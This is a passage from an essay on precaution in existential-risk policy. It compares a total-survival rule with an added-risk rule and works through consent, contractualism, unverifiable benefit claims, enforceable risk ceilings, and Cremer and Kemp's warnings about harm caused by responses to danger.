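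The regulation of arsenic in American drinking water shows how a precaution can backfire. The Clinton administration wanted to cut the legal limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion. Each year, this would have cost more than $200 million and saved between 5 and just over 100 lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency later worried that the cost of removing arsenic would force some local water companies to close, and that their customers would dig private wells containing even more arsenic.

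Such cases don't show that the risks on the two sides are equal, or that regulation usually does more harm than good. One measure can also reduce several dangers at once. China, for example, has used nuclear power to reduce both greenhouse gases and other air pollution. Sunstein asks regulators to consider the full range of effects, but offers no replacement for the precautionary principle. The total-survival rule considers the full range of effects on one outcome, survival, so risk-risk analysis supports using that rule and better estimating what each precaution would do.

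### Causing a danger and failing to remove one

Many people think it is worse to poison a well than to leave a naturally poisoned one untreated, even if the same number of people die. By the same reasoning, a government that causes a catastrophe does something worse than one that fails to prevent it. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, notes that many philosophers believe in a right not to have others put us at risk, but run into notorious puzzles when they try to say exactly what it involves.

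Almost everything people do puts someone at risk, so an absolute right not to be exposed to risk would forbid even driving to work. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, the philosopher Hansson (2003) starts instead from a right that other considerations can override. He holds that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but nearly everyone benefits from the roads.

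A simple way to account for this distinction is to give extra weight to the catastrophes that a policy causes. Out of 1,000 histories, Policy B leads to 20 more catastrophes than the baseline in the first period and about 24 fewer afterwards. This advantage is so small that B is no longer worthwhile if causing a catastrophe is more than about 1.2 times as bad as failing to prevent one.

In the earlier break-even example, a one-time risk of 1 percent took about 50 years to offset. If causing a catastrophe were ten times as bad as failing to prevent one, offsetting that risk would take 527 years. This test is much stricter, but policies with large enough benefits would still pass it, whereas the added-risk rule imposes a complete ban.

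The distinction also doesn't explain why the added-risk rule rejects Policy C. Halting research creates no new danger, though it leaves people less protected later. Someone who objects mainly to causing harm should mind C much less than B. A critic could answer that forcibly stopping a rescuer also causes harm, but the case against C would still be weaker than the case against releasing a virus.

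The distinction matters most when some people suffer to protect others. A surgeon who kills one patient to save five does something terrible. When the same people face both the early and later risks, a policy like B is closer to the risky surgery in Bostrom's comparison, which wrongs nobody if the patient agrees. In that case, the argument supports requiring a clear margin of benefit in addition to the total-survival rule, but it leaves open whether the people affected agree to the risk.

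### Consent

Nobody can ask eight billion people for permission, and people who aren't yet born can't give it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, requiring actual consent would give every member of society a veto over actions that put them at risk. One objector could then block a vaccine programme and leave everyone else with the baseline risk, to which they haven't consented either. The lack of unanimous consent therefore counts against every option.

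Philosophers have asked instead what each person would have reason to accept. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) develops this idea within contractualism, the view that an action is right if one can justify it to each individual. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints one by one, so many small complaints can't add up to outweigh a large one.

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains Frick's approach with one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines. The first would save them all but paralyse one leg in each child. The second would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying, so about 1,000 would die. The third would save 999,000 children unharmed but fail for the other 1,000, whose names are known.

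Frick prefers the second vaccine to the first because it gives each child better prospects. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. Afterwards, one could tell each family that the choice was in their child's interest. Frick rejects the third vaccine because nobody could say this to the 1,000 children it was certain to fail.

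Rüger objects that Frick's approach makes too much depend on whether we know who the victims will be. He imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, with one box weaker than the rest. The villain will either shoot at the weak box, killing the hostage inside, or shoot at the other 25, permanently disfiguring those hostages but killing nobody. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists would save her. If the glass is opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak box, each hostage has a better expected outcome when the villain shoots at it, so Frick's approach would let the hostage inside die. Rüger thinks making the glass opaque shouldn't change the answer.

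This objection has less force against a policy whose only danger is extinction. In the vaccine and hostage cases, some people are sure to suffer while others benefit, whether or not anyone knows who they are. When the risk is extinction, everyone alive at the time survives or dies together, so no unidentified group suffers for the safety of the rest.

### Who bears the risk and who benefits

But people who live at different times face different risks. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe during a person's life in the three-period example. For someone born in a later period, this chance is conditional on humanity having survived until then.

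| Periods a person lives through | Risk under the baseline | Risk under Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| First and second | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| All three | 5.9% | 5.4% |
| Second and third | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| Third only | 2.0% | 0.5% |

Nearly everyone now alive gains from Policy B if each period lasts a year, but everyone now alive loses if each lasts a century. If each lasts 20 years, most children gain and most old people lose. The old are then in a similar position to the 1,000 children whom the third vaccine can't help, because we can identify both groups in advance.

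Comparing complaints one by one doesn't necessarily favour people who live only in the first period. They face 2 extra percentage points of risk under B, while people who live in the second and third periods would face about 2.5 extra points if the government refused B. If people who aren't yet born can have complaints, the stronger complaint is therefore against refusing. The first group's complaint is weaker still if they are old, because they have fewer years to lose.

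Hansson's idea of a fair system suggests another reply. Suppose each generation accepts one extra percentage point of risk to protect later generations, and inherits protection that removes two. Every generation except the first gains. People who are old today grew up with vaccines and medicines that earlier generations took risks to develop, so asking them to take some risk in turn isn't obviously unfair.

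The unequal distribution of benefits is a good reason to limit the extra risk any one generation has to bear, though it doesn't refute the total-survival rule. It is also a reason to prefer policies whose benefits arrive soon enough for the people who took the risk to enjoy them.

### Benefits that may never arrive

The protection promised by Policy B might never arrive. If later risk would stay at 2 percent per period without it, B is worthwhile only if the protection has at least an 81 percent chance of arriving in full.

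The same doubt makes Policy C look better. C lowers risk immediately, and the later danger from halting research is also only a forecast. If that extra danger has less than about an even chance of appearing, C gives humanity a better chance of survival than the baseline. Someone who distrusts all long forecasts should therefore halt the research, but the added-risk rule forbids halting it.

This argument supports making better estimates, corrected for error as already described, and adopting policies that rely less on promises. For example, a government could fund the safeguards before it permits the dangerous work, or let each stage begin only when the protection promised for the previous stage exists.

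### Claims that nobody can check

A company that profits from a dangerous technology has a financial incentive to claim that the technology will make the world safer later. Nobody can check that claim until after the company has made its money and exposed humanity to the risk.

Suppose ten projects each carry a 1 percent risk, and each owner claims their project will reduce later risk by 2 percentage points. Only three of the claims are true. Approving all ten projects adds about 10 points of risk and removes about 6, so rejecting them all is safer, even though it loses three good projects. If reviewers can identify five of the seven false claims, approving the remaining five projects adds about 5 points and removes about 6, which is slightly safer than rejecting all ten.

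It can therefore follow from the total-survival rule that officials shouldn't apply it themselves. If they can't tell true claims from false ones, humanity may have a better chance of survival when they refuse every project that adds risk. This is probably the best argument for the added-risk rule. It justifies the rule as a procedure for officials who are easy to mislead, and it weakens as they get better at checking claims.

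In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) defends the strong principle partly because it makes firms research the dangers of their own activities. A government could also require firms to support the benefits they claim. A company that wanted credit for a future safeguard would have to convince assessors who gain nothing from approving the project. The government would still compare policies by total survival probability, but it would give no weight to unsupported promises.

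People can also misuse precaution. Sunstein observes that European farmers have invoked it to hold back American competitors, who rely much more on genetically modified crops. A leading AI company could likewise exaggerate the danger posed by new entrants while playing down the danger it poses itself.

### A limit that inspectors can enforce

A limit on present risk is easier to enforce than a limit on total risk, because an inspector can count a laboratory's infections this year but can't observe the pandemics its research will prevent in 2060. Under such a limit, a company also can't excuse a violation by pointing to distant benefits. The monthly caps proposed for AI have the same advantages.

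The added-risk rule applies to every period, so it requires long forecasts and isn't really such a limit. Officials who checked only the first period would approve Policy C, which gives humanity the lowest chance of survival.

A near-term limit works better as a constraint alongside the total-survival rule. A 5 percent ceiling on risk in any period would allow B but forbid a gamble with a 20 percent risk, whatever its supporters promised. The ceiling would occasionally block a gamble worth taking, but that may be acceptable when nobody can check the promises.

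### Harm from the response itself

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) contains the best-known warning in existential risk research about dangerous remedies. Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the harm that a response to a danger may cause. They think the field's most influential ideas make such harm especially likely, because if survival matters more than almost anything else, leaders can use it to justify almost any policy.

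Cremer and Kemp give the example of nuclear weapons in the United States, where the threat of sudden war became the reason for letting the president alone order a nuclear attack and for unprecedented military secrecy. They argue that this made the country less democratic without necessarily making it safer. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster. The study is suggestive, but governments may use more powers when a disaster is going badly in ways that those measures miss.

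Cremer and Kemp mainly criticize Bostrom's proposal for a world in which a new invention would let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. He considers preventive policing and constant worldwide surveillance, with everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp fear that an aspiring dictator could use such recommendations, and they doubt that mass surveillance would work.

The total-survival rule already requires counting the risk that emergency powers lead to permanent tyranny or a worse war, so an estimate that omits this risk is mistaken. But the rule gives no weight to decades of lost freedom or an unjust war that humanity would survive. Preventing such harms requires separate constraints, such as independent courts and time limits on emergency powers.

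Cremer and Kemp also criticise Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent failure to reach a very advanced level of technology. By that definition, a society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Counting stagnation as a catastrophe can reverse the ranking of policies. Suppose a permanent halt to dangerous technology gives humanity a 90 percent chance of avoiding extinction, and continued progress gives it 80 percent. The halt is better if only extinction counts, but it is certain to end in catastrophe if stagnation counts too. Anyone who ranks policies by survival probability should therefore specify which outcomes count as survival.

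A plan to develop the safest technologies first would require predicting which inventions will prove dangerous decades before they exist. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can do this. They think outright bans may be simpler, and mention a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. Their doubt is reasonable, but choosing what to ban requires similar predictions. A worldwide ban on a technology that is easy to hide might also need the kind of surveillance they fear.

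They want citizens' assemblies to debate policies to reduce existential risk and the wider public to approve them, since the public will bear the consequences. They expect voters to reject extreme sacrifices and cite surveys showing little support for using nuclear weapons. Public approval would partly answer the objection about consent, although a majority in one country can't consent on behalf of the rest of the world.
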